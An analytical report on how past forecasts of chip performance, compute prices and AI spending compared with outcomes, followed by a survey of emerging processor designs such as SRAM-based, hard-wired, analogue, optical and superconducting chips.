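Chipmakers forecast their own technology for more than two decades. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition* (2001), or ITRS, was a consensus forecast by experts from Europe, Japan, Korea, Taiwan and the US, covering the next 15 years.

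Its forecast for memory held up well. In a table that Kahng (2002) reproduced in a presentation, the half-pitch of DRAM (half the distance between neighbouring wires) shrinks to 45 nanometres in 2010 and 22 in 2016. Manufacturers began selling DRAM with features below 20 nanometres in 2016, so the industry kept to a 15-year schedule or slightly beat it.

The same table badly overestimated clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second:

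| Year | Roadmap's clock speed (GHz) | Fast PC processors (GHz) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2001 (1999 edition) | 2.1 | 2 |
| 2010 (2001 edition) | 11.5 | about 3.5 |
| 2016 (2001 edition) | 28.8 | about 4 |

The two-year forecast was right, as Design & Reuse's *Processor technology pace may slightly accelerate in 2001 technology roadmap* (2001) reported at the time. The nine-year forecast was about three times too high, and the 15-year forecast was about seven times too high. Intel's technology chief, Pat Gelsinger, made a larger mistake in April 2002 when he predicted that processors would reach 30 GHz by 2010, as quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies*.

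Heat explains the failure. The power a chip uses for switching is roughly proportional to

capacitance × voltage² × clock speed

Designers had been lowering the voltage with each generation, which let them raise the clock speed without overheating the chip. In the mid-2000s the voltage stopped falling at around one volt, because transistors leak too much current below that. After that, a sevenfold increase in clock speed would have produced roughly seven times the heat. The 2007 roadmap used a limit of about 120 watts per processor, and by 2013 the roadmap's forecast growth rate for clock speed had fallen from 41% a year to 4%.

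The roadmap also misjudged lithography, the printing of circuits onto wafers. Shelden (2002), in *Review of the 2001 ITRS update*, expected conventional optical lithography to last through the 65-nanometre generation. The next generation, 45 nanometres, was due in 2010, and extreme-ultraviolet light was a leading candidate to replace the old method. Chipmakers didn't use extreme-ultraviolet machines in volume until around 2019, about nine years late. In the meantime, they kept shrinking circuits by putting water between the lens and the wafer and by printing each layer in several passes.

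The forecasts for size may have done better partly because companies used them as a plan. Equipment makers, chemical suppliers and chip designers all invested to be ready for the same date, but this coordination could not lower the voltage.

### Predictions that Moore's law was ending

Forecasts of the end of Moore's law have often been right that one source of progress would run out but wrong about the cost of computing. Anyone who predicted in 2004 that clock speeds would stop rising was correct, but designers then kept improving performance by putting several processors on each chip.

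AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) documented a slowdown. For a quarter of a century, computing had become ten times cheaper about every four years. By 2017, the price of computing on the cheapest 32-bit hardware was falling tenfold every 10 to 16 years, so the amount of computing a dollar could buy was growing by 15% to 26% a year, down from 78%.

For 32-bit arithmetic on data-centre chips, even that was too optimistic. Nvidia's Rubin is about 12 times as fast as the P100 of 2016 at 32 bits, but at analysts' price of $55,000 it costs about seven times as much in constant dollars, so performance per dollar rose only 1.7-fold in ten years. The comparison is loose because AI Impacts tracked the cheapest chips of any kind. Meanwhile, AI developers moved to tensor cores and shorter number formats, and by Epoch AI's measure, performance per dollar rose about 37-fold between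 the P100 and the GB300. People who expected a slowdown missed this gain because they had measured 32-bit arithmetic.

In September 2022, Nvidia's Jensen Huang declared Moore's law dead, meaning that buyers could no longer expect twice the performance for the same money every year and a half. His claim held until mid-2024, as performance per dollar barely improved. Around then, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar argument in his widely read essay series, *Situational Awareness*. Its chapter *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* (2024) called Moore's law "glacial" and predicted that gains in performance per dollar would slow if anything, because AI chips were already highly specialised and had moved to 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. Performance per dollar instead grew by roughly 100% a year over the next year and a half.

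Aschenbrenner's reasoning about number formats could still prove right, because there are few bits left to remove. His timing was wrong because he wrote at the end of a chip generation, when recent data always look flat.

### Hardware prices in forecasts of advanced AI

People who forecast when AI will match human abilities need a price for computing, and several of them published one. Ajeya Cotra's biological-anchors report of 2020 estimated how much computation it would take to train a human-level AI, then asked when somebody could afford it. Tom Davidson's takeoff model of 2023 added the effect of AI speeding up its own development. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, has a compute forecast of its own. The table puts their assumptions, and those of a 2022 forecasting tournament, into the same units as the measured trends:

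| Source | Yearly gain in performance per dollar | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cotra, 2020 | 32% | 2.5 years |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 (2024–2050) | 18% | 4.1 years |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | 35% | 2.3 years |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 (2023–2027) | 35% | 2.3 years |
| Measured, Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 16-bit, after inflation | 38% | 2.2 years |
| Measured, chips by spending, with the GB300 at its 8-bit speed | 40% | 2.1 years |
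| Measured, chips by spending, as published | 49% | 1.7 years |

All four assumed rates were too slow, though three were close. Over five years, Cotra's rate gives a fourfold gain, compared with a 5.0-fold gain at 38% a year.

Cotra's starting value was a bigger problem. The report assumed that one 2020 dollar would buy 0.4 quintillion (0.4 × 10^18) operations in 2025. An H100 working at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed does 1.4 quintillion operations an hour. At the October 2025 rent of $1.70 an hour, that is 0.84 quintillion per dollar, or about 1.0 quintillion per 2020 dollar. Counting only the chip's purchase price, spread evenly over five years, gives about 3.0 quintillion. The report's figure was therefore 2.6 to 7.5 times too low, and the growth rate accounts for only a small part of the gap.

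In 2022, Cotra raised the forecast for 2025 to 3.8 quintillion FLOP per dollar. This is close to the value based on purchase price but almost four times the one based on rental price. If a forecast doesn't specify which price it uses, its accuracy depends on which one it is compared with.

Cotra had described these hardware prices as the estimates "most likely to be knowably mistaken", but the most consequential mistake was about algorithms. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review, concludes that Cotra and Davidson both came close on the price of computing and on companies' willingness to spend. They expected better algorithms to increase what each operation could achieve by about 30% a year, but the real figure was about 200%. Mostly for that reason, Cotra's report put human-level AI in the 2050s, decades later than most forecasters now expect, even though its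 hardware assumptions were sound.

For *AI 2027*, Dean (2025) projected in *Compute Forecast* that the full cost of owning one H100-equivalent would be $25,000 in 2025, $20,000 in 2026 and $15,000 in 2027. At $38 million per megawatt and 480 GB300 chips per megawatt, each GB300 costs about $79,000, including its share of the site. That is $21,000 per H100-equivalent if the chip runs at 4 bits and $31,000 at 8 bits, so the forecast was good for buyers who can use 4-bit arithmetic but too low for everyone else. Bernstein's figures for Rubin imply about $18,000 at 8 bits, so the 2027 forecast is possible but probably a little too low.

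Dean also predicted Rubin's speed by multiplying the gains from a larger die, a new manufacturing process and other improvements. He predicted 6,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, 2.4 times the B200's speed. Rubin does 4,000 trillion, or 1.6 times the B200's speed. But its 8-bit speed rose 3.5-fold, which a forecast based on 16-bit arithmetic could not include. The forecast repeated the mistake of 2017 on a smaller scale, because within 18 months Nvidia had put its effort into a different kind of arithmetic.

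Dean correctly identified high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging as the bottlenecks in chip production. But the projected cost fell by 20% to 25% every year, and the projection did not account for the effect of a memory shortage on prices.

### Total spending

Forecasts of total spending have been wrong more often, and by larger margins, than forecasts of unit cost. Unit cost depends mainly on engineering and manufacturing, while spending also depends on how much money investors will risk, which can double in a year.

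Forecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament estimated both. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* converts the answers of the tournament's superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier tournaments, into Cotra's units. Their median forecast for late 2024 was 0.7 quintillion operations per 2021 dollar. At late-2024 rental prices, an H100 provided about 0.8 quintillion, so their forecast was more accurate than Cotra's.

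The superforecasters did far worse on spending. Their median forecast for the most expensive training run was $35 million, and the top of their 90% range was only $70 million. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, probably cost around $400 million to train. Cotra's forecast of $1 billion in 2020 dollars was about three times too high. The superforecasters answered two years after Cotra, when OpenAI was already training GPT-4, but their median was more than ten times too low.

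They answered before ChatGPT came out and before Microsoft's largest investment in OpenAI, but Microsoft had already put $1 billion into the company in 2019, much of it as computing.

Aschenbrenner forecast the cost of whole clusters, the groups of linked chips on which companies train models. His essay expected the largest to grow tenfold every two years:

| Year | H100-equivalents | Power | Cost |
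| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 100,000 | 0.1 GW | billions |
| 2026 | 1 million | 1 GW | tens of billions |
| 2028 | 10 million | 10 GW | hundreds of billions |
| 2030 | 100 million | 100 GW | over $1 trillion |

Aschenbrenner calculated the last cost by taking $25,000 for an H100 and doubling it to cover the rest of the cluster. At that price, 100 million H100s would have cost $5 trillion in 2024. Six years of 35% annual gains divide that by six, leaving about $0.8 trillion, and he expected new power plants to add to it. With gains of 49% a year, the same cluster would cost less than $0.5 trillion. Even a sizeable error in the price of chips changes the answer much less than the assumed thousandfold growth in cluster size.

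So far the forecast has done well. In early 2025 it looked too fast, because the largest system, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips, while the trend called for about 300,000 that year. By November 2026, Epoch AI put its successor, Colossus 2, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. At $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, Colossus 2, with 1.25 gigawatts, would have cost about $47 billion. The cost prediction of "tens of billions" was broad enough that it was likely to be right, but the predictions for chip count and power were specific, and both came true on time.

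Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, made the projection that is easiest to check. They collected data on 500 systems from 2019 to 2025 and fitted trends to those that were among the world's ten fastest when they opened. Each year, these systems' computing speed had grown 2.5-fold, their power needs 2.0-fold and their hardware cost 1.9-fold. They extended these trends from Colossus in March 2025 to June 2030, and projected that the leading system would then have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts.

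Applying the same growth rates up to November 2026 gives a direct comparison with Colossus 2:

| | Trend for November 2026 | Colossus 2 | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100-equivalents | 950,000 | 1.5 million | 1.6 |
| Facility power | 0.97 GW | 1.7 GW | 1.8 |
| Servers and networks | $21 billion | $32 billion | 1.6 |
| Cost per H100-equivalent | $22,000 | $22,000 | 1.0 |

The cost of Colossus 2 is an estimate based on Epoch AI's figure of $26 billion per gigawatt of IT power, so the exact match in the last row is partly luck. Still, Pilz and colleagues got the price of computing about right and underestimated how much computing one company would buy.

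"Trends in AI Supercomputers" named power as the likely main obstacle to growth, and by early 2025 nobody had publicly reported a campus larger than one gigawatt. xAI got around the power constraint by using gas turbines. Reaching the projected 9 gigawatts by June 2030 now requires growth of about 60% a year, much less than the annual doubling the paper measured.

The next large system fits the projection better. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion campus to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. Pilz and colleagues' trend gives 2.7 million for that month, and Aschenbrenner's gives about 5.6 million. If Hyperion opens on time, the largest system's computing power would then have to double every year to match the 2030 projection, and Aschenbrenner's 10 million by 2028 would look unattainable.

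Forecasts of industry-wide spending were also low. For 2026, Aschenbrenner expected about $500 billion of AI investment and Dean expected $600 billion. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put worldwide spending on data centres that year at almost $1 trillion. That figure includes ordinary data centres, but even Dean's higher forecast would be right only if they made up about two-fifths of the total.

More of that money than expected went into computing. Dean forecast that chipmakers would produce 11 million H100-equivalents in 2025. Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to almost 16 million sold, or about 14 million with the GB300 counted at its 8-bit speed. In February 2026, Dean's colleagues scored their own scenario in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. They found that overall AI progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace but compute growth was mostly on schedule.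 The possible exception was the largest single training run, which by their best guess had not grown much since GPT-4.5. Companies were buying the chips the scenario had predicted but using more of them for work other than the largest training run.

### Experts, trend lines and solar panels

Research on energy technologies suggests that extrapolating from past data predicts costs better than asking experts, even though experts know about new designs and planned factories. In 2021, Meng, Way and colleagues compared cost forecasts that experts had given in surveys with forecasts from simple models, such as Moore's and Wright's laws, and checked both against actual costs in 2019. The models' central forecasts were generally closer, and their ranges contained the actual cost much more often because the experts' ranges were narrower. Nearly all the forecasts, from both experts and models, underestimated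 progress.

AI chips offer a small test of the same kind. Epoch AI's 2022 trend line for GPUs, based on past prices, had a doubling time of 2.5 years. Superforecasters' answers that year implied 4.1 years, with a 90% range from 2.6 to 7.5. The doubling times measured since then, 1.7 to 2.2 years, are below that range and closer to the trend line.

But their forecast runs to 2050, and they gave reasons to expect a slowdown later, including physical limits and scarce materials. One of the tournament's questions is about the lowest price of a billion operations per second on a widely used processor at the end of 2030. At their rate, computing would become 2.3 times cheaper between the end of 2025 and the end of 2030, compared with a median of five times cheaper under the 18-year trend.

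A forecaster also has to choose which past trend to extend, and that choice limits how objective a model can be. The trends that Epoch AI compared in 2022 had doubling times ranging from 1.1 years for Huang's law, which ignores price, to 4.4 years for one series of performance per dollar.

Solar power is the usual example of experts being too cautious. Panel prices fell by about 11% a year for decades, while official projections repeatedly showed the decline slowing. Solar panels and AI chips have similar learning curves. Chips improve faster each year largely because their total production, measured in computing power, doubles much more often.

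Solar panels are an imperfect guide to AI chip costs. A watt from a new panel is as useful as a watt from an old one, but a 4-bit operation can't always replace a 16-bit one. Dozens of companies sell nearly identical panels at close to cost, whereas Nvidia's gross margin is above 70%, so a learning curve for chip prices reflects market power as well as manufacturing experience. Solar is also famous because it succeeded, so it may not be typical. Nuclear power plants became more expensive as companies built more of them, and the cost of data-centre buildings has so far followed that pattern more closely than solar's.

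Solar's history is most useful as a guide to shortages. In the mid-2000s, panels stopped getting cheaper for several years because refined silicon was scarce. New silicon factories then opened, and prices fell steeply towards the old trend. Memory prices could follow the same path after 2027. Treating the current $53 per gigabyte as permanent would be the same mistake as extrapolating from solar prices between 2004 and 2008.

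### The pattern of errors

Forecasters of AI hardware have mostly underestimated how fast chips would improve and how much companies would spend. The forward curve for B200 rental prices also did not reflect the same surge in demand. Opening dates are the main exception, because both developers and outside analysts expected data centres to open sooner than they did. Forecasters also greatly overestimated clock speeds, which they had extrapolated without checking what limited them.

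The errors grew with the length of the forecast, but less regularly than the formulas assume:

| Forecast | Years ahead | Error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips produced in 2025 (Dean) | under 1 | 1.2 to 1.4 times too low |
| Largest system's hardware cost (Pilz and colleagues) | 1.7 | 1.6 times too low |
| Most expensive training run (superforecasters) | 2 to 3 | over 10 times too low |
| Operations per dollar in 2025 (Cotra) | 5 | 2.6 to 7.5 times too low |
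| Most expensive training run (Cotra) | 5 | 3 times too high |
| Clock speed in 2010 (ITRS) | 9 | 3 times too high |
| Clock speed in 2016 (ITRS) | 15 | 7 times too high |

The worst short-range miss was in a forecast of spending. The worst miss in unit cost came largely from a bad starting value, which forecasters can avoid by carefully checking today's price before projecting it.

Stated ranges performed poorly. The top of the superforecasters' range for the cost of a training run was less than a fifth of the actual cost. Pilz and colleagues gave a 90% interval of 1.8-fold to 2.1-fold for yearly growth in hardware cost, which implies $19 billion to $25 billion by November 2026, well short of the estimated $32 billion. That interval describes the past trend, so it was not meant to cover a single company's decision to build faster. Cotra's model used fixed rates for how quickly computing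 becomes cheaper and how quickly algorithms improve. According to Astral Codex Ten, this made the result overconfident, and the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast.

The 90% range for the price of computing, a 1.2-fold to 21-fold fall by 2030, allows for an error of about a factor of four in either direction. Cotra's five-year miss would fit within that margin when measured by rental prices, but not by purchase prices. The range for total spending must be wider, because spending depends on both the price of computing and how much of it companies will want, and both are uncertain.

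## New kinds of processor that could cut the cost

A 21-fold fall in cost by 2030 would probably require a new kind of processor, and several companies are building candidates. Most are designed to reduce the time and energy spent moving data, because data movement now limits AI work more often than arithmetic does.

### Why memory holds chips back

A language model first reads the prompt, a stage called prefill, and then writes the answer one token at a time, a stage called decode. During prefill, the chip processes many tokens at once, so it can use each weight it fetches from memory many times, but during decode it has to fetch the weights again for every new token. *FengHuang* (2025) finds that decode in Qwen3, an open model, needs about 100 times as many bytes per operation as prefill.

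Whether memory or arithmetic limits a task depends on what *XQuant* (2025) calls the chip's ridge point:

ridge point = peak operations per second / bytes per second from memory

A chip's ridge point is the number of operations it must do on each byte it loads to keep its arithmetic circuits fully busy. If a task does fewer, the circuits have to wait for data. Nvidia's Rubin GPU can do 17,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second and read 19.2 trillion bytes per second, so its ridge point is about 910 operations per byte. When it writes an answer for a single user, it does only one multiplication and one addition with each one-byte weight, so its arithmetic circuits are busy about 0.2% of the time.

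Serving 455 users together would in theory bring that to 100%, because they share the model's weights. But the chip also has to read separate stored data for each user's conversation, and this data grows as the conversation gets longer. The mismatch is also getting worse. Nvidia's GB300 rack had a ridge point of 625.

Etched, a chip startup, argued in 2024 that memory was not the bottleneck for modern models. Its example was a batch in which Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, reads 2,048 tokens for one user and writes one token for each of 127 others. At 16 bits, the batch needs 304 trillion operations and loads about 212 GB, or more than 1,400 operations per byte. Above about 206 operations per byte, Nvidia's H200 is limited at that precision by its computing speed rather than its memory bandwidth.

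The arithmetic in Etched's example is right, but nearly all the work in the batch is reading input tokens. The 127 written tokens alone would need only 84 operations per byte. Reasoning models and agents write far more than the example assumes. This is partly why *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a review, predicts that future gains will come more from moving less data than from adding arithmetic capacity.

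### What an energy saving is worth

Companies often advertise new processors by their energy efficiency, which has a limited effect on cost. In Epoch AI's model of a one-gigawatt site, electricity accounts for $0.6 billion of the $8.5 billion yearly cost. More efficient processors would also reduce the need for buildings and for power and cooling equipment, which together cost another $1.6 billion a year. GPUs draw about 57% of the site's IT power, so processors that cost the same to buy but used no energy would save 57% of the combined $2.2 billion, or about $1.3 billion a year. This is 15% of the total cost.

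A tenfold gain in energy efficiency would cut the cost by 13%, and a hundredfold gain would cut it by just under 15%. The gain is worth more to a company that can't get a larger grid connection, because it can install more processors on the same power supply and earn money from them. But a new processor has to do more work per dollar of purchase price to cut the cost by a large amount.

### Keeping the model in on-chip memory

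One way to avoid waiting for memory is to store the model on the processor itself. The memory used for this, SRAM, sits beside the arithmetic circuits and is very fast, but it takes up far more silicon per bit than high-bandwidth memory. Nvidia's Groq 3 chip relies on SRAM. The table compares it with Rubin, using figures from Nvidia and from Wccftech's *NVIDIA Unveils Vera Rubin With Groq’s LPX to Break Into Inference*:

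| | Rubin GPU | Groq 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memory | 288 GB | 0.5 GB |
| Memory speed (TB/s) | 19.2 | 150 |
| 8-bit speed (trillion operations/s) | 17,500 | 1,200 |
| Ridge point (operations per byte) | 910 | 8 |

A Groq 3 chip can therefore keep its arithmetic circuits busy with only a few users, which makes it suitable for fast answers, but it has little memory. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025) points out that fast memory is fully useful only if all the data the model is using fits in it. Nvidia's LPX rack holds 256 of these chips, with 128 GB of fast memory in total. A model with a trillion 8-bit weights would fill eight such racks, whereas a single Vera Rubin rack could hold 20 copies of it.

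Nvidia's solution is to use both. Rubin GPUs process the long prompts and conversations, and Groq chips help write each token faster. Buyers therefore need both Rubin and LPX racks, plus fast connections and software to divide every layer of the model between them. Each tray of eight Groq chips also has its own host processor and network hardware, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production*.

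Nvidia obtained the design in December 2025 under a non-exclusive licence, according to CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU* (2026). 3DTested's *How Nvidia's $20 billion Groq 3 LPU deal* (2026) puts the price at $20 billion, including the staff who moved to Nvidia. The LPX went into full production in August 2026 with Nebius as its first cloud customer, but the size of the order is undisclosed (권, *엔비디아, '삼성 생산' 추론칩 '그록3' 양산 돌입…네비우스 첫 고객*, 2026).

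In a test by the independent firm Artificial Analysis, the system wrote 3,400 tokens a second with Gemma 4 31B, an open model, and a 100,000-token context. According to Nvidia, that was four times as fast as the nearest alternative. Nvidia's announcement doesn't give the number format or the number of chips, so we can't work out the cost per token from this result. Huang has acknowledged that Groq's chips raise that cost. Nvidia's projections for the combined system include customers who pay up to $150 per million tokens, and the company promises ten times the revenue per watt. Such a product could be very profitable without making AI computing cheaper.

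Groq 3 does have one indirect cost advantage. Samsung makes the chip, which needs no high-bandwidth memory, so Nvidia can produce more of these chips without using up the scarcest parts needed for its GPUs.

Cerebras, another chip company, gets more on-chip memory by making one processor out of almost an entire wafer. According to Willison (2024), in *28th August 2024*, the processor has 57 times the area of an H100 and 44 GB of memory. Artificial Analysis measured Cerebras running Llama 3.1 70B at 446 tokens a second in 2024, and TechPowerUp reported that the quality of the answers matched Meta's 16-bit version. At 16 bits, the model's weights take up 140 GB, so holding them in on-chip memory takes at least four wafers.

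If a Cerebras wafer cost the $17,000 that TSMC charges for a B200 wafer, its 44 GB of on-chip memory would cost about $390 per gigabyte. High-bandwidth memory cost about $17 per gigabyte in mid-2026, and Bernstein expects it to cost $53 in 2027, which is still about a seventh of the on-chip figure. The $390 somewhat overstates the cost of Cerebras's memory, because the $17,000 also pays for 900,000 processing cores. Still, on-chip memory is an expensive place to keep weights that a model seldom uses.

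Cerebras sells its machines to companies and rents them out through the cloud. It is listed on Nasdaq and announced a joint system with AMD in July 2026. Like Nvidia with Groq, AMD is adding fast decode hardware to its GPUs and still selling the GPUs.

### Building the model into the circuits

Taalas, a Canadian startup, goes further by building the weights into the chip's transistors and wiring, so they never have to be fetched from memory. Its first chip, the HC1, runs only Llama 3.1 8B. Taalas says the chip has an area of 815 square millimetres, about the same as one B200 die, and 53 billion transistors. That is between six and seven transistors per weight, counting the transistors used for everything else on the chip.

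Taalas measured about 17,000 tokens a second for one user, with 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. *Taalas HC1*, by kaitchup, whose writer has worked for Taalas as a contractor, gives about 2,000 for Cerebras and 600 for Groq on the same model. Willison (2026), an outsider, tried the public demonstration and reported in *20th February 2026* that it was so fast that a video would have looked like a screenshot.

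Bajic, who runs Taalas, admits in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that the chip's mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit weights makes its answers somewhat worse than a GPU's. He also claims that the system costs a twentieth as much to build and uses a tenth of the power. The claimed saving on construction matters far more for cost than the saving on power. The chip draws about 200 watts, according to Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026). At Epoch AI's electricity price, a million tokens would then need about 0.03 cents' worth of electricity.

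Customers may stop wanting the model built into the chip. Owners can adjust it slightly with small sets of extra weights, but any larger change requires a new chip. At a 10% cost of capital, the yearly charge is 26.4% of the chip's price if the chip is useful for five years and 110% if it is useful for only one. That 4.2-fold increase would reduce a 20-fold saving on the purchase price to less than fivefold. If the chip were useful for only six months, the saving would be about 2.5-fold.

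The delay between a model's release and the chip's launch also reduces the saving. Llama 3.1 8B was 19 months old when Taalas launched the HC1 in February 2026. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms reduce the cost of a given ability by a factor of about 3.2 a year. At that rate, a newer model could have offered the same ability on ordinary hardware at about a sixth of the cost, leaving the chip with only a threefold advantage. Taalas says it can now make a chip for a new model in two months. If so, the loss from waiting would be only about 20%, and how long people keep using a model would matter much more.

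Model size is another obstacle. At the HC1's density, a trillion-weight model would need 125 chips. If each cost as much as a B200 die, the silicon would cost about $55,000, which isn't prohibitive for a machine that serves many users. But the largest models now use only a small part of their weights for each token (about 3% of the trillion in Kimi K2). A GPU keeps the rest in fairly cheap memory, while a hard-wired chip needs circuits for every weight.

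So far Taalas has offered only a test service. It planned to put a leading model on its second-generation chips in the winter of 2026. AMD agreed in August to buy the company and intends to combine Taalas's technology with its own GPUs (AMD, 2026). This arrangement would suit a hard-wired chip well if the chip ran a small, stable model and the GPUs beside it ran newer or larger ones.

Etched made a less extreme bet. In 2024 it announced Sohu, a chip that would run any transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, but nothing else. Etched calculated that only 3.3% of an H100's transistors do matrix multiplication and proposed to use the rest of the space for more arithmetic. It acknowledged that "our chips will be useless" if another design replaced transformers.

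Etched claimed that eight Sohu chips would process 500,000 tokens a second on Llama 70B at 8 bits, the same as 160 H100s, which would make each Sohu 20 times as fast as an H100. If that counts tokens read as well as written, each Sohu does about 8,750 trillion operations a second. At the 90% utilisation Etched claimed, its peak speed would be about five times an H100's. The remaining factor of four arises because the H100s in the comparison reach only 22% of their peak, and better software can narrow that gap without a new chip. Rubin's peak 8-bit speed is already 1.8 times the peak that Etched's claim implies for Sohu.

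Etched has since stopped restricting its hardware to transformers. In StorageNewsletter's *Etched Raises $300M at a $10.3 Billion Valuation to Scale Production* (2026), the company says its hardware supports models of any design, including non-transformers such as Mamba. In *Frontier Inference Clusters* (2026), Etched now emphasises arithmetic circuits that run at less than half the usual voltage, which could cut their switching energy by more than three-quarters. But transistors switch more slowly at low voltage, so the chip needs more of them to reach the same speed. Etched says it can sustain over 80% of peak speed on trillion-weight models, but the announcement gives no token rate for any named model.

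Etched claims more than $1 billion in customer contracts. *Inference chip startup Etched raises $700M more at $21B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the company's first customer, the investment firm Jane Street, installed one rack in July 2026. The Next Web's *Etched raises $700M at a $21B valuation led by Jane Street* reports that Jane Street also led the investment round, so its order is weaker evidence of demand than an order from an unconnected buyer would be.

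That first rack took three years. Shorter design times would make specialised chips less risky. Roach (2026), in *‘This is how AI should be used’*, reports that OpenAI developed its own chip, Jalapeño, in half the usual time with the help of AI. If other companies can do the same, a chip can be more specialised and still arrive while the model it was designed for is in use.

### Analogue computing inside memory

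In a digital chip, memory stores a weight and a separate circuit multiplies by it. An analogue chip can do both in the same place. It stores each weight as the conductance G of a tiny device in a grid and applies the inputs as voltages V. By Ohm's law, the current through each device is the product of the two, and currents that meet on the same wire add up:

I = G₁V₁ + G₂V₂ + G₃V₃ + …

Each wire carries the result of many multiplications and additions at once, and the weights never move. *Energy Efficient Software Hardware CoDesign for Machine Learning* (2026) lists this approach among the ways to cut the energy used to access memory.

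Computing this way also introduces errors, because no two devices are identical, their conductance drifts over time, and the currents are noisy. The rest of the computer is digital, so the chip has to convert the inputs to voltages and the currents back to numbers. Each extra bit of precision at least doubles the energy needed to convert the currents. A larger grid does more multiplications per conversion, but it also accumulates more noise.

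IBM has published some of the strongest measurements. In 2023, Ambrogio and colleagues described in *Nature* a chip with 35 million phase-change memory devices, which store a value in the structure of a glassy material. The chip did up to 12.4 trillion operations per joule. Five of the chips together held a speech-recognition model with 45 million weights and nearly matched the accuracy of ordinary software. Le Gallo and colleagues reported in *Nature Electronics* the same year that a 64-core chip with 8-bit inputs and outputs did 9.76 trillion operations per joule in its faster but less precise mode.

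These results looked much better in 2023 than they do now. Nvidia's specifications for a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin GPUs imply 7 trillion 8-bit operations per joule, including the energy used by the rest of the site's equipment, whereas IBM's figures cover only the chips. A newer manufacturing process would improve IBM's figures, but capacity is a bigger problem. Storing a trillion weights would take about 110,000 chips at the density of the speech chips. Many analogue memories are also slow to rewrite and wear out, so digital circuits would still have to handle each conversation's stored data, which changes with every token.

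The companies closest to selling analogue processors have mostly chosen smaller devices, where battery life matters more than cost per operation. EnCharge AI, for example, announced a chip for laptops and workstations in 2025 and claimed it could perform more than 200 trillion operations a second. A less radical option for data centres is to do ordinary digital arithmetic in or near the memory, which shortens the distance data travels without adding noise. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) recommends this approach and doesn't list analogue computing among its four main research directions.

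### Computing with light

An optical processor represents numbers by the strength or phase of light. Modulators on a chip multiply the light by each weight, and detectors add up the results. Light can cross the chip while losing little energy, and several colours can share one path. But nearly everything before and after the multiplication is electronic, so an optical processor needs the same kinds of converters as an analogue one. Its components are also far larger than transistors, and it has no dense optical memory for the weights.

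The best demonstration on ordinary AI models comes from the startup Lightmatter, in a paper by Ahmed and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025. Their processor ran ResNet, which classifies images, and BERT, a small language model, with accuracy close to that of 32-bit digital arithmetic. It did 65.5 trillion operations a second in a 16-bit format in which groups of numbers share a scale, and it used 78 watts of electrical power plus 1.6 watts of light. Compared with digital chips at 16 bits, that is slow and not especially efficient:

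| | Speed (trillion operations/s) | Trillion operations per joule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lightmatter's processor | 65.5 | 0.8 |
| Nvidia H100, chip module only | 989 | 1.4 |
| Nvidia Rubin, including its share of the site | 4,000 | 1.6 |

One Rubin GPU does as much 16-bit arithmetic as 61 of these processors. Running real models accurately was an achievement, since earlier optical chips had mostly handled toy problems. But Lightmatter would have to make the design many times faster and cheaper before it affected a cost forecast, and the company's commercial products are optical links rather than processors.

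### Optical links between chips

Optical links only carry data, and they are already common in data centres. Copper wires lose too much of a fast signal after a metre or two, so longer connections use fibre. Usually a plug-in module at the edge of a network switch turns the electrical signal into light. A newer method, called co-packaged optics, puts the converter next to the switch chip, which shortens the electrical path and saves power.

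Google has used optical switches for years. In 2023, Jouppi and colleagues described a Google supercomputer with 4,096 TPU v4 chips, in which small mirrors redirect light between groups of chips. The optical equipment accounted for less than 5% of the system's cost and less than 3% of its power. Broadcom began delivering Ethernet switches with co-packaged optics in 2024. Nvidia announced its own in 2025, with the first due in early 2026, and claimed they were 3.5 times as power-efficient as plug-in modules.

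Even if that claim is right, the direct saving would be small. Equipment outside the servers draws about 12% of the IT power in Epoch AI's model. If all of it were optical networking and became 3.5 times as efficient, the site's yearly cost would fall by about 2%. The indirect gain could be larger, because fast links over longer distances would let many more chips share their memory and work as one machine. Better network layouts can provide some of the same benefit. Nvidia says its Multiplane design can connect 512,000 GPUs with two layers of switches instead of three, which also means buying fewer optical parts.

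### Superconducting, reversible and thermodynamic computing

Superconducting chips use materials that carry current without resistance, and their switches need thousands of times less energy than transistors. The chips must be kept at about 4 degrees above absolute zero. Even a perfect refrigerator would need (300 − 4) / 4, or 74 joules of work, to remove one joule of heat at that temperature, and large real ones need several hundred. Superconducting memory is also much less dense than ordinary memory, which is a serious drawback for AI. Snowcap Compute, a startup founded to build these chips, claimed in 2025 that they would do 25 times as much work per watt, even counting the energy used for cooling. It planned a first basic chip by the end of 2026 and complete systems later. If the chips cost no more per operation than GPUs, a 25-fold gain in efficiency would save about 14% of a site's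 yearly cost.

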